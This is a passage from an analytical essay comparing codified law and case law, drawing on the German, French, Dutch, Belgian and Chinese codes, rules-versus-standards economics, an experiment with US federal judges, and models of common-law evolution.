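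Litigants seem to have invoked the doctrine more often since it was codified, though Lutzi gives no count. One customer relied on it to get out of a two-year internet contract after moving house. But the courts have mostly kept to their earlier case law. Lutzi found a few new applications, such as gifts from parents to a son-in-law, and thinks judges would probably have arrived at them without the reform. If so, codification hardly changed how cases were decided.

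It also raised new questions. Scholars disagreed about whether section 313 overlapped with the section on impossible performance, which the legislature had rewritten at the same time. They also disagreed about whether the parties had to try to renegotiate before going to court. In its explanatory materials the legislature said that they should, but section 313 did not mention renegotiation. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice held that the section imposes this duty, and that a party who refuses to negotiate may have to pay damages. Nine years after the reform, readers again needed a court decision to know all of the section's consequences.

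### What France kept and what it reversed

The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport au Président de la République relatif à l'ordonnance no 2016-131* (2016), published with the new law, gives legal certainty as the law's main aim. The old articles no longer reflected the law in force, because judges had interpreted them by analogy and sometimes against their wording. The ministry wanted people to be able to understand the law without a specialist. It also hoped to attract foreign businesses, some of which thought French law complex and unpredictable.

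The ministry argued that case law fluctuates by nature and that only written law can provide certainty. This goes too far, since the French rule on liability for things in one's keeping has changed little since 1930 although judges made it. But case law on some questions had fluctuated, and the ministry presented most of the reform as writing down established solutions. The new articles treated the case law in different ways:

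| Article | Question | Answer in earlier case law | Answer in the new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1165 | If the parties to a service contract agreed no price, may the provider set it? | Yes, but the provider pays damages for abuse | The same |
| 1170 | Is a clause void if it empties a party's main obligation of its substance? | Yes, but decisions conflicted on how far this went | Yes |
| 1186 | If one of several linked contracts ends, do the others end too? | Courts wavered between two tests | Yes, in two defined situations |
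| 1195 | May a judge revise a contract after an unforeseeable change of circumstances? | No | Yes, if performance has become excessively costly |
| 1221 | May a party insist on exact performance whatever it costs the other side? | Yes, if performance is possible | Not if the cost is manifestly disproportionate to the benefit |

Article 1170 comes from a dispute with the courier Chronopost, which had promised to deliver a company's bid for a contract by noon the next day and delivered it late. The courier's terms limited compensation to the price of the delivery. In 1996 the Court of Cassation struck out that limit because it contradicted the courier's essential promise to be punctual. Even here, the drafters had to choose between versions of the case law. The ministry acknowledges that later decisions on such clauses were sometimes irreconcilable, and that some went further than the new article,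 which strikes out a clause limiting liability for an essential obligation only if it makes the promise empty.

The government abandoned one of the best-known rules in French law when it adopted Article 1195. Under contracts of 1560 and 1567, the owner of the Craponne canal in Provence maintained it in return for fixed charges from neighboring landowners. By the nineteenth century the charges were worth almost nothing, and a court of appeal raised them. The Court of Cassation quashed that decision in 1876. According to Terré and Lequette in *De Galliffet c/ Commune de Pélissanne*, the principle is that courts may not revise a contract, however fair the revision might seem to them.

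That rule was harsh, but a supplier could rely on it for 140 years. Under Article 1195, a party may ask to renegotiate if an unforeseeable change has made its performance "excessively onerous" and it had not accepted that risk. It must keep performing in the meantime. If the talks fail, the parties can agree to end the contract or jointly ask a judge to adapt it. If they cannot agree on either within a reasonable time, one party alone may ask the judge to revise or end the contract.

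The article doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as excessive, or how a judge should set the new terms. On this point, the reform made the law fairer but less predictable. Parties who know about the article can avoid the uncertainty by excluding it in their contract.

The judge's power to revise contracts was unsettled for a while. Under a 2015 draft, one party could ask a judge only to end the contract. The government added the power to revise it in the final text, but the Senate removed that power when Parliament was considering ratification of the reform. Houlié (2018), in *Amendement no CL4*, proposed restoring it, and a committee of the Assemblée nationale agreed.

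The government left civil liability for a later reform and merely renumbered the five old articles on the subject.

### The Dutch and Belgian codes

The Netherlands replaced its code more thoroughly. In 1947 the government asked the law professor Eduard Meijers to write a new one, but its central books did not take effect until 1992. They merge civil and commercial law and include an article on unforeseen circumstances that draws on the German case law. A Dutch judge may set aside a contract term if relying on it would be unacceptable under standards of "reasonableness and fairness". Critics say the code gives judges too much discretion.

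Belgium, which had kept Napoleon's code, has been replacing it book by book since 2020. The new book on obligations, in force since 2023, lets judges adapt contracts to unforeseen circumstances, which Belgian courts had refused to do. The book on liability, which followed in 2025, makes the keeper of a defective thing liable without fault. Belgian judges had already drawn that rule from the same phrase the French judges used in *Jand'heur*.

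### What readers gained and lost

Recodification helps most when the drafters settle a doubt with a plain rule. French courts had been inconsistent about when a contract made at a distance is formed. Under the new code, it is formed when the acceptance reaches the person who made the offer, a rule that someone doing business by post can understand without a lawyer. Article 1170 helps less, because a courier's customer can now learn that some limits on compensation are void but may still need the decided cases to judge a particular clause.

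The change also creates uncertainty for people who already knew the law. Mallet-Bricout, in *La réforme française du droit des contrats, réussite et failles*, quotes the law professor Hugo Barbier's view that any new legislation opens a period of insecurity because courts have not yet ruled on it. The government tried to limit this by keeping much of the old law, but it dropped the concept of *cause*, roughly the reason a party takes on an obligation, on which judges had based decisions such as *Chronopost*. Lawyers now have to work out which of those decisions still apply under articles that don't use the word, and judges have to decide how much weight to give them, as English and Californian judges did under their codes.

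Old contracts also remain in force after a reform. Vogel, in *Un bilan 6 ans après de la réforme du droit français*, describes three coexisting regimes. The old law governs contracts made before October 2016, the reformed text governs those made in the next two years, and the text as Parliament amended it in 2018 governs later ones. A lawyer advising on a long lease therefore first has to check when it was made.

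French judges sometimes used the reformed code's wording in cases governed by the old law. Before the reform, the Court of Cassation had held that a customer could insist on the demolition and rebuilding of a house that was 33 centimeters too low. Article 1221 was meant to prevent such results. The court then used the article's wording in two cases about apartment blocks that were larger than their estate's rules allowed, although the agreements predated the article. It let the buildings stand and awarded the neighbors only damages. In July 2023 it applied the same test to customers who ask for the cost of demolition and rebuilding instead of the work itself, an extension the code does not provide for.

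Judges also narrowed Article 1171, another new provision, which strikes out terms in standard-form contracts that create a "significant imbalance" between the parties' rights and obligations. In January 2022, in a case about a restaurant's equipment lease, the Court of Cassation held that the article applies only where the special rules on unfair terms in the commercial and consumer codes do not. Members of Parliament had considered writing this limit into the article in 2018, but the justice minister thought their debates made it clear enough, and the article does not state it.

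These decisions show that the text and the case law began to diverge again within about six years. Determining whether contract disputes became more or less common would require counts of similar disputes before and after the reform.

### China's code and its official cases

China decided how judges should use case law before it had built up around the civil code, which took effect in January 2021. Judges apply the code alongside cases that the Supreme People's Court selects and edits. Since 2011 the court has published "guiding cases", which lower courts must consult and follow in similar disputes. *The Firm Guiding Hand of the Supreme People's Court and Administrative Cases*, a post on the legal scholar Susan Finder's blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor, quotes a former judge who calls them binding in practice. But the court had issued only 224 of them by February 2024.

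That month it opened the People's Court Case Database to the public, with 3,711 cases. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Launches Database to Help Judges Make More Uniform Decisions* (2024) reported that the aim was to stop judges from ruling differently in similar cases. Some people feared that the new database would replace a much larger public database of original judgments. Most entries in the new database are "reference cases", edited summaries of judgments that officials have reviewed and approved.

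Judges have to search the database, but accounts differ on what they must do with the results. According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (2024), they must rule in line with similar cases. Finder writes that a judge may use a reference case in reasoning about a dispute but may not base the judgment on it, and apparently need not cite it. If Finder is right, the losing party may never learn that a reference case influenced the result. French litigants had the same difficulty when the Court of Cassation left its own precedents out of its judgments.

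The database held 5,216 reference cases on 23 December 2025, still a small number for a country of China's size. Finder searched an earlier version for "sexual harassment" and found three cases. She also asked a few experienced judges in major cities about the database. Several said it had too few cases on any one subject to compare, and one complained that the summaries left out too many facts, as well as the case numbers needed to find the original judgments. Officials can also remove cases they no longer think appropriate, which keeps the collection current but means that people may lose a case they relied on when making plans.

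Much of the other guidance Chinese judges receive is not public. Since July 2023 they have been able to ask higher courts legal questions on an internal platform, much as Prussian judges once consulted the royal commission. The platform's answers are not binding. Judges had asked more than 650,000 questions by the end of August 2024, and the Supreme People's Court had published only nine batches of selected answers. In a 2026 post, Finder listed seven channels through which the court's administrative division guides lower courts, including an internal newsletter.

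Some of this material eventually becomes published law. The court drew on questions from the platform for a general interpretation it issued in December 2025, and legislators sometimes adopt rules from guiding cases. Until then, the unpublished answers may help judges decide similar cases alike, but the parties have no notice of them.

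## Is choosing between code and case law the same as choosing between rules and standards?

The French reform of 2016 settled that a contract made at a distance begins when the acceptance arrives. English judges answered the same question in 1818, without any legislation. Wool dealers had offered wool by letter, the buyers posted their acceptance, and the dealers sold the wool to someone else before the acceptance arrived. The court held that the buyers already had a contract, and English law has since treated a posted acceptance as binding from the moment of posting. A merchant can plan equally well under either rule.

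Codes are therefore not the only source of exact rules. The choice between code and case law concerns where a norm is written and who wrote it. The choice between a rule and a standard concerns when its content is fixed, before people act or when a court judges what they did. Lawmakers can combine the two choices in four ways:

| | Code | Case law |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Limitation period: under section 195 of the BGB, the usual deadline for suing is three years. | Postal acceptance rule: a posted acceptance binds both sides from posting. |
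| **Standard** | Section 242 of the BGB: a debtor must perform as good faith requires. | Negligence: people must take reasonable care not to injure others. |

Suppose a German carpenter delivers a table in March 2023 and the customer never pays. The three-year limitation period normally runs from the end of that year, so the carpenter can work out from a calendar that the deadline to sue is the end of 2026. Section 242 is in the same code, but a creditor in 1923 could not have learned from it how much a debtor owed after the inflation. Similarly, an English shopkeeper who mops the floor and puts out no warning sign cannot be sure of being liable if a customer slips ten minutes later, because a court will decide whether ten minutes was too long.

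Comparing the German limitation period with the English duty of care suggests that codes make law more predictable, but comparing the German section 242 with the English postal rule suggests the opposite.

The two choices are still related in practice. A legislature can set a time limit of three years without showing that three is better than four, while judges have to justify a decision from existing law and the dispute in front of them, which seldom yields a number. English judges did include 21 years in their formula for how long a donor could tie up property, but they took that number from the age at which an heir legally became an adult.

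### What it costs to decide in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) gives the standard economic analysis. A rule usually costs more to create, because the lawmaker has to investigate the problem and settle the answer beforehand. A standard costs more to use, because people deciding how to act and judges have to work out what it requires each time.

Suppose a rule costs 100,000 to write and 10 to apply in each court case, while a standard costs 10,000 to write and 100 to apply. The rule costs 90,000 more at the start and saves 90 per case, so the two cost the same after 1,000 cases:

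| Court cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 1,010,000 |

Whether a legislature should write a rule therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. How long a creditor may wait to sue is a question in nearly every case of an unpaid bill, so it makes sense for the legislature to answer it once. Writing a rule for a kind of unfairness that may never happen again would waste the legislature's time.

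Court cases are only part of the cost, since many people who are never sued also want to know the law. Suppose 2,000 people ask a lawyer before they act, and an answer costs 20 under the rule and 110 under the standard. Even with only 100 court cases, the rule is now cheaper, at a total of 141,000 against 240,000 for the standard.

Some people will not seek legal advice if it is expensive. Someone who would gain 50 from knowing the law will pay 20 for advice about a rule but not 110 for advice about a standard, and so will have to guess what the standard requires. Kaplow argues that conduct is therefore more likely to reflect a rule published in advance than a standard that gets its content afterwards. This argument rests on advance notice, so it also applies to judge-made rules if people can find them cheaply, but a rule spread across forty judgments may cost as much to learn as a standard.

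The calculation assumes that both norms lead to equally good decisions, which critics of rules deny. Under a speed limit, a careful driver can be punished for exceeding it on an empty road, while a driver who stays below it but goes too fast for the fog is not. But some of this crudeness comes from a lack of detail. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a law is and when lawmakers supply that detail as separate questions. A legislature could set different limits for fog, rain and empty roads, and a judge applying a standard of reasonable speed could consider only the speedometer reading. However, each refinement would give judges more words to interpret, as in Prussia's code.

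### How standards harden and rules soften

A norm can also change from a standard to a rule, or the reverse, while its wording stays the same. When a court decides what reasonable care requires in a common situation and later courts follow that decision, people who act afterwards have something close to a rule.

In 1927 the US Supreme Court tried to turn part of the duty of care into a fixed rule, in a case about a driver killed by a train at a crossing where a building had hidden the track. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out to look. He thought courts should settle such requirements once and for all when the proper conduct was clear. Seven years later the court heard the case of a truck driver whose view had been blocked by boxcars. He had stopped, looked and listened, but had stayed in his seat. Justice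 Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that a train might arrive while a driver was climbing back in. The court limited the 1927 decision and left it to a jury to decide whether the truck driver had been careful enough. The court had moved from a standard towards a rule and back again without any legislation.

Hardening can save a lot of money. In the example above, suppose the first 50 cases under the standard settle the recurring questions, so that each later case costs 10 instead of 100. The total for 10,000 cases is then 114,500, compared with 200,000 for a rule written at the start, because nobody paid to investigate the whole problem beforehand. But the parties to those first 50 cases, and everyone else who had to plan before the decisions came out, acted without notice. The figure also leaves out what later lawyers spend finding the 50 cases and working out what they stand for. German commentaries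 on section 242 reduce that cost by sorting the decisions into groups.

Exceptions, by contrast, can make a rule more like a standard. In 1974 the English Court of Appeal considered an option to buy a house that had to be exercised "by notice in writing". The buyer's letter was lost in the post. Under the postal rule, posting it would have been enough, but the judges held that the rule did not apply because these words required the notice to arrive. One judge added that the rule should give way wherever it would produce manifest inconvenience and absurdity, so a lawyer relying on it now has to consider whether a judge might find the result absurd.

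Rules in codes can also leave room for judgment. The German three-year limitation period normally starts only once the creditor knows of the claim, or would know of it but for gross negligence, so a judge may have to apply a standard to decide when it starts. German courts also use section 242 to stop debtors from invoking the deadline after persuading a creditor not to sue. How far judges allow such exceptions depends partly on their training. Masferrer notes that the "Exegetical School", dominant in mid-nineteenth-century France, expected judges to apply the Civil Code mechanically, contrary to what Portalis had intended.

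### Do rules bind judges more tightly?

Most lawyers expect judges to follow a rule more consistently than a standard. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested this on 61 US federal judges. In their preregistered experiment, each judge had 50 minutes to decide one question in a fictitious case about a car accident.

A woman had been badly hurt while a friend was driving. A previous judge had set damages for her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover the full amount, while Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000. The participants had to decide which state's law applied. They received the previous judge's findings, a memorandum from each side, and the full text of the cases and statutes cited.

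The experimenters varied three things at random. The first was where the judges sat. Some sat in Wyoming, where a fixed rule requires the law of the place where the accident happened, and others in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The second was which of the two states whose law might apply was the site of the accident, with both friends living in the other. The third was whether the victim or the driver was the more sympathetic character, for instance a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

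South Dakota's standard lists several connections for judges to weigh, including the place of the injury and the parties' homes. According to an official comment, when the issue is damages, the parties' shared home state is likely to have the most significant relationship. The state's supreme court had applied the law of the shared home in two cases in the early 1990s, one about a passenger's fall from the steps of a bus in Missouri and the other about a defamatory letter. Klerman and Spamann thought this part of the standard had "morphed into a rule" and counted the law of the shared home as the correct answer.

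Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, who repeated the experiment with a language model, reprint the judges' decisions. Sorted by what the law required, they are:

| Type of law | Place of accident | Shared home | Legally correct choice | Judges who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 |
| Rule | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 |
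| Standard | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 |
| Standard | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 |

Judges followed the law in 10 of 13 cases under the rule (77 percent) and in 22 of 48 under the standard (46 percent). The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence is thin. If the type of law made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. Only 13 judges worked under the rule, and if two of the ten who followed the law had not, the rate would have fallen to 62 percent. Klerman and Spamann reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain more than standards in a 2021 draft, but their published abstract calls the evidence weak at best. They found no sign that sympathy for either party mattered.

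The cap seems to have mattered more. When the law pointed to full compensation, 23 of 33 judges followed it, but only 9 of 28 did when it pointed to the cap. A lawyer who ignored the rule or standard and always predicted full compensation would have been right in 42 of the 61 cases, compared with 32 for one who always predicted the legally correct answer.

These figures also separate two senses of predictability, advance notice to the parties and agreement among judges. The standard gave poor notice, because a reader of the two South Dakota precedents would have been wrong more often than right. But the judges applying it agreed fairly often. In each scenario most of them chose Nebraska law, and together these majorities came to 33 of 48, or 69 percent, compared with 77 percent under the rule. They apparently agreed because many of them disliked the cap, a dislike the parties could not have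 learned about from any text.

The gap is weak evidence for an effect of rules, however, because the rule and the standard also differed in what they required. A judge who preferred the law of the place of the accident would have appeared to follow the law in Wyoming and disregard it in South Dakota, whatever form the law took. In a later summary, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report with some surprise that judges who should have applied the standard tended to decide by the old place-of-accident rule. A cleaner experiment would have given another group of judges a fixed rule requiring the law of the shared home.

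Posner and Saran also doubt that the standard had only one correct answer. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, and called the friends' shared home state of Nebraska "trivial" by comparison. That choice is defensible under a test that requires judges to weigh connections. But of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer under the standard, 14 mistakenly said that the friends lived in different states, because they looked at where the driver had moved after the accident.

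Even the rule left room for disagreement. The two judges who refused to apply the cap under the rule both relied on a public policy exception, so they avoided the rule in the one kind of case where they seem to have disliked its result.

Outside the laboratory, judges have clerks, colleagues and more time, and a higher court can reverse them. Chen and Frankenreiter, in *Judicial Compliance in District Courts*, studied cases that were already pending when a higher court issued a relevant decision. They used the random assignment of appeal judges to isolate the decision's effect, and found that it made lower courts 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule the same way. Law evidently influences judges more than the laboratory results alone suggest, although this study did not compare rules with standards.

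### Which arguments about codes are about rules?

Several of the best-known arguments for and against codes depend on the assumption that codes consist of rules. Carter's objection to fixing formulas for future transactions applies as much to Holmes's instruction to get out and look as to any article of a code, but it has little force against section 242. The English judges who opposed fixed definitions of crimes in the 1850s were also objecting to rules. In favor of codes, James Nelson's claim that Montanans can learn the law by reading a section holds for a deadline but not for a duty of good faith. Hedemann's warning about general clauses is an argument against standards, and an English lawyer could make the same argument about reasonable care.

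Other arguments do concern codes themselves. Bentham complained that ordinary people cannot find the law, and even an exact rule gives them no notice if it exists only in law reports. Case law also gives a rule no official wording, so lawyers can disagree about how far the postal rule extends even though its core is clear. Mary Arden argues that a code can settle a doubt before anyone sues, while Leoni feared that a legislature would keep rewriting the text.

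Bentham's comparison with training a dog combines both kinds of argument. People can learn a norm's content from a code before they act only to the extent that the code contains rules, because a legislature that enacts a standard such as "good faith" leaves judges to supply the content afterwards. But Bentham also objected to applying new law to past acts, and for that objection it matters whether a legislature or a court makes the law. If New York's legislature, rather than its highest court, had introduced the duty of reasonable care for animals, dog owners would normally have had warning of the change, but they would still have had to guess how much care was enough.

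## Does case law become better and more predictable over time?

When judges work out what reasonable care requires, the people in the first few disputes learn the answer too late to act on it. This drawback would be easier to accept if case law improved with each dispute and then settled down. Since the 1970s, economists have built models in which the law does improve, in the sense that its rules become more efficient and lower the combined cost of accidents, precautions and lawsuits. But courts may not keep an efficient rule once they reach it, and they can follow a bad one for a century.

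### Why bad rules might go to court more often

Richard Posner claimed in 1973 that the common law tends towards efficiency, mainly because judges prefer efficient rules. Rubin (1998) notes in *Judge Made Law* that the claim lacked a mechanism. Paul Rubin and George Priest each proposed one in 1977 that does not depend on what judges want. Both argued that people go to court more often over bad rules than over good ones, which gives judges more chances to replace the bad ones.

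Miceli's *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits* (2008) explains how Rubin's and Priest's versions differ. Rubin assumed that both sides expect many similar disputes, as a railway and a large landowner along its line might. They consider the future cost of a bad rule, so they have a reason to fight it instead of settling. In Priest's version, the parties may never meet again, but a bad rule still leads to more trials because it causes victims larger losses, and people are more likely to go to trial when more money is at stake.

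Suppose that 300 jurisdictions each have either a good rule or a bad rule on some question. In any year, the bad rule has a 20 percent chance of going to court and the good rule has a 10 percent chance. The judges have no view on efficiency and replace whichever rule is before them half the time. Eventually the numbers settle at this balance:

| | Bad rule | Good rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with the rule | 100 | 200 |
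| Lawsuits over it each year | 20 | 20 |
| Jurisdictions that abandon it each year | 10 | 10 |

The good rule prevails in two thirds of the jurisdictions, although no judge was trying to improve the law. But every year ten jurisdictions abandon the good rule and ten others adopt it. In any one jurisdiction, the good rule lasts 20 years on average and the bad rule lasts 10, so courts reverse the law about once every 15 years and never settle on either rule.

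Efficiency and stability are therefore different results, and Rubin and Priest's argument supports only the claim about efficiency. Each reversal also surprises the people whose dispute prompted it. According to *Crafting Social Rules*, some scholars think researchers should have compared the stability of people's expectations instead.

Stricter adherence to precedent would make the law more stable. If judges replaced the rule in only one lawsuit in ten, it would be reversed about every 75 years instead of every 15. The good rule would still prevail two thirds of the time, because precedent protects good and bad rules equally. Miceli proves this for a more general model, in which the strength of precedent affects how fast the law changes but not where it ends up.

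Which rule prevails depends heavily on the judges. If they replaced the good rule in three quarters of the lawsuits over it, and the bad rule in only a quarter, the good rule would prevail just 40 percent of the time. A moderate bias against the good rule is enough to cancel the advantage litigants give it.

It is also unclear whether bad rules are litigated more often than good ones. Miceli compares strict liability, under which people who cause accidents pay even if they were careful, with a rule under which they never pay. Strict liability may be the better rule because it prevents accidents. But victims are likely to win under it, so they are more willing to go to trial over the accidents that still happen. The better rule may therefore be litigated more often, which would give judges more chances to abandon it.

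Even judges who want efficient rules may lack the information to find them. Rubin reports Gillian Hadfield's objection that judges see a biased sample of disputes, because the existing rules affect which disputes arise. The theory that pressure from litigants shapes the law is not much help in forecasting it because, as Todd Zywicki of George Mason University notes, scholars have used such pressure to explain both the common law's historical tendency towards efficient rules and its more recent movement away from them.

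### Biased judges who change the law a little at a time

Other economists began with the judges. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) builds its model around a dog that bites a man. The owner should use a leash whenever the dog's aggressiveness and the crowdedness of the place, each measured from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1.

In the first case, only the dog's temperament comes up. The judge rules that owners are liable if their dog's aggressiveness is at least 0.5. If all combinations of dog and place are equally common, this rule gives the wrong answer in a quarter of cases. It excuses the owner of a fairly gentle dog on a packed playground and penalizes the owner of a fairly fierce one in an empty forest.

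A later judge must keep the 0.5 threshold but may distinguish the precedent by also considering how crowded the location is. The best available refinement makes owners of gentler dogs liable where crowding is at least 0.75, and owners of fiercer dogs liable where it is at least 0.25. This reduces the share of wrong decisions to one eighth.

The later judge may also use this freedom to favor one side. If the first judge made every owner liable, a judge who sympathizes with owners could limit liability to the most crowded places, which would practically abolish it. But Gennaioli and Shleifer find that distinguishing improves the law on average, even if judges are extremely biased, because the biases tend to cancel out and the added fact makes the rule more accurate. They call this the Cardozo Theorem, after Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another".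 They think, however, that a rule would become fully efficient only under implausibly strict conditions.

The result depends on three assumptions: judges differ in which side they favor; changing the law takes effort, so only judges who strongly dislike a precedent change it; and they do so by distinguishing the precedent, not overruling it. When Gennaioli and Shleifer let judges overrule precedents instead, the law became volatile and did not tend towards efficiency. A judge who favors victims can then discard the previous judge's rule, and the next judge can discard that one, so the law does not accumulate information.

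In their model, the law becomes more accurate, but that may not make it easier to predict. The law stops changing once a judge has added the second fact, because the model has no third. New facts keep coming up in real disputes, and each further exception can make the law harder to predict, as it did for animal owners in New York.

Ponzetto and Fernandez were more hopeful in a 2008 article, in which judges can move the threshold itself. In *Stare Decisis* (2010), they explain why the threshold would move gradually. Judges have to write an opinion presenting their decision as consistent with precedent, which takes more work the further they depart from it. Each judge therefore moves the law only part of the way towards the rule they would prefer.

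To see the effect, put the dog's aggressiveness on a scale from 0 to 100 and suppose that the best threshold for liability is 50. Half the judges favor victims and want 30, and the other half favor owners and want 70. The table compares judges who move the threshold a quarter of the way towards their own preference with judges who can change it as much as they like without effort:

| Case | Judge's preference | Threshold if large changes are hard | Threshold if changes are free |
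|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 62.5 | 70 |
| 3 | 30 | 54 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 48 | 30 |
| 5 | 70 | 54 | 70 |

If large changes are hard, the threshold drifts towards 50 and then usually stays within about 8 points of it. It never settles completely, but a dog owner can make a fair guess at next year's law. If judges can change it without difficulty, the threshold is always 20 points away from 50, and the owner has to guess who the next judge will be. *Statute Law or Case Law?* (Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, 2008) summarizes Ponzetto and Fernandez's conclusion that case law eventually leads to better and more predictable decisions than statutes. This is close to Leoni's view that slow, case-by-case change gives people long-run certainty.

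In the model, the law is sure to be good only if the judges' biases balance around the best rule. If three quarters of them wanted 70, the threshold would hover around 60 instead of 50, and the law would be at least as stable as before but worse. According to Fernandez and Ponzetto, case law becomes both fully efficient and permanent if judges can observe every relevant fact and none of them wants a rule that they know to be inefficient.

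The assumption that larger changes take more effort is equally important. Fernandez and Ponzetto find that if large and small changes took the same effort, and judges still could not observe every relevant fact, case law would show "sharp variability, yet no evolutionary tendency". They reject the assumption of equal effort because real case law usually changes gradually. But courts sometimes make large changes, as in *Flanders v Goodfellow*.

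The model also leaves out much of what makes case law hard to predict. Everyone in it knows exactly where the threshold is, but real lawyers have to infer a ruling's scope from the judgment. They also have to keep checking the latest decisions if judges keep making small changes to the law.

### Judges who rule after the event

Luca Anderlini, Leonardo Felli and Alessandro Riboni start from a different problem, which would arise even if all judges wanted the same thing: courts rule after people have acted. Strong patents, for example, encourage companies to invest in research, but once an invention exists, a court can benefit the public by letting competitors copy it. A judge who cares about everyone's welfare is therefore tempted to allow copying in the present case, although companies that expect such rulings will invest less.

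Anderlini, Felli and Riboni (2013), in *Why Stare Decisis?*, argue that precedent reduces the temptation to be lenient because a strict ruling today also binds later courts. Case law improves for a while but stops improving before it is fully efficient. As strict precedents cover more kinds of cases, there is less to gain from adding another, while the benefit of leniency in the present case stays the same, so judges who still have discretion eventually choose leniency.

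A statute avoids the problem by committing courts in advance, but it cannot adapt to individual cases. Anderlini and colleagues (2008) conclude that statutes work better where cases are alike and conditions seldom change, and suggest inheritance as an example. Case law works better where cases vary or conditions change quickly, as in finance.

*Legal efficiency and consistency* (Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, *European Economic Review*, 2020) compares common law with civil law directly. In its model, a landowner decides how much to invest, and the law determines what share of the proceeds the owner keeps. A neighbor can take the rest. Judges are either conservative or active. Conservative judges follow the code or the latest precedent to the letter, while active judges try to maximize welfare. Under civil law, active judges may depart from the code, but only within a fixed range.

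An example with made-up numbers shows how the model works. Half the judges are conservative. The neighbor's gains count twice as much as the owner's, which makes 67 percent the best share for the owner to keep. Active civil-law judges may depart from the code by ten percentage points. Active common-law judges give each later period 90 percent of the weight of the one before. The model then gives these shares:

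| | Conservative judge | Active judge |
|---|---|---|
| Civil law | 72% | 62% |
| Common law | 47% | 47% |

The legislature expects active judges to be lenient, so it writes a code that is stricter than it wants. Under this code, the owner keeps too much before a conservative judge and too little before an active one. Under common law, an active judge sets a precedent of 47 percent, balancing the temptation to be lenient against the harm to future investment. Conservative judges follow that precedent, and later active judges face the same choice and make the same decision.

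Common-law decisions are therefore more consistent in this model, contrary to what supporters of codes usually expect. In this example, they are also further from the best rule, and civil law produces more welfare. With other numbers, common law can produce more.

The result on consistency follows closely from the model's assumptions. In the model, all active judges want the same thing. Anderlini and colleagues acknowledge that common-law decisions would also vary if judges favored different sides. The model's civil-law judges also ignore earlier decisions entirely, unlike those in Fon and Parisi's model of *jurisprudence constante*.

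The model also does not measure how much advance notice the law gives. Unlike real investors, its landowners learn which kind of judge they will have before they invest, so even the inconsistent decisions of civil-law judges surprise nobody.

In Anderlini and colleagues' model, when economic conditions change from time to time, common-law judges adjust their precedents, but cautiously, because conservative judges might keep applying a new precedent after conditions have changed back. Civil-law judges do not respond at all. But the model never lets the legislature amend its code, which is how codes are usually updated.

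### A test on 461 decisions

The best way to choose among these models is to follow a real doctrine over several decades. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) does this for the economic loss rule in American construction disputes from 1970 to 2005. Posner and Shleifer had a stake in the theory, since Posner had proposed in 1973 that the common law tends towards efficiency and Shleifer had co-written the dog-bite model.

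The economic loss rule stops people from suing in tort over a purely financial loss. Suppose a builder installs windows so badly that they let in rain. If the only loss is the cost of refitting them, the owner must rely on a contract or warranty. If the water also ruins the furniture, the owner can sue the builder in tort. The economic argument for the rule is that people in the building trade know their business better than a judge does and can decide in their contracts who should bear such losses.

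Construction seemed a good place to look for convergence because the industry is similar across states and its technology changed little during the period. Niblett and colleagues found 1,171 cases in a legal database, then discarded the irrelevant ones and separated cases that contained more than one dispute, leaving 461 state appellate decisions. They read each decision to see whether the court had applied the rule or made an exception. Because they recorded the legal rule and not just who won, their results depend less on which disputes people chose to appeal.

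They also separated exceptions that most states accept, such as fraud or damage to other property, from disputed exceptions that other courts had rejected. One disputed exception is a duty on builders to protect owners from purely financial loss. The courts applied the rule without exception in 63 percent of the decisions, made a widely accepted exception in 25 percent and a disputed one in 12 percent.

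If case law converges on an efficient rule, the disputed exceptions should gradually disappear. They became less common until the mid-1990s, when they accounted for about a tenth of decisions, but then became more common again. Niblett and colleagues remark that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have reported that the law had converged. The later courts were mostly adopting exceptions that courts elsewhere had already considered and rejected, rather than inventing new ones.

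States also went different ways. In Colorado, courts consistently held that builders owed owners a duty to avoid financial loss, while courts in neighboring Utah rejected it. The five states with the most decisions differed widely in how often they made exceptions:

| State | Decisions | Any exception | Disputed exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 34 | 53% | 9% |
| Florida | 47 | 40% | 6% |
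| Ohio | 32 | 38% | 6% |
| Illinois | 56 | 32% | 7% |
| New York | 44 | 16% | 5% |

Exceptions were becoming less common in California but more common in Florida, Illinois and New York. Niblett and colleagues could not attribute the differences among states to region, economic growth, how states choose their judges or the judges' politics. Experience seemed to matter, since in states with more than ten decisions, courts made disputed exceptions more often in their first ten than in later ones. But even states with many decisions were making more of them by the end of the period.

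Sympathy for the weaker party explains only part of the pattern. Courts made disputed exceptions in about 18 percent of cases where an economically weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, sued a strong defendant, compared with 7 percent when both sides were strong. But the rate was also about 18 percent when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, though there were only 34 such cases.

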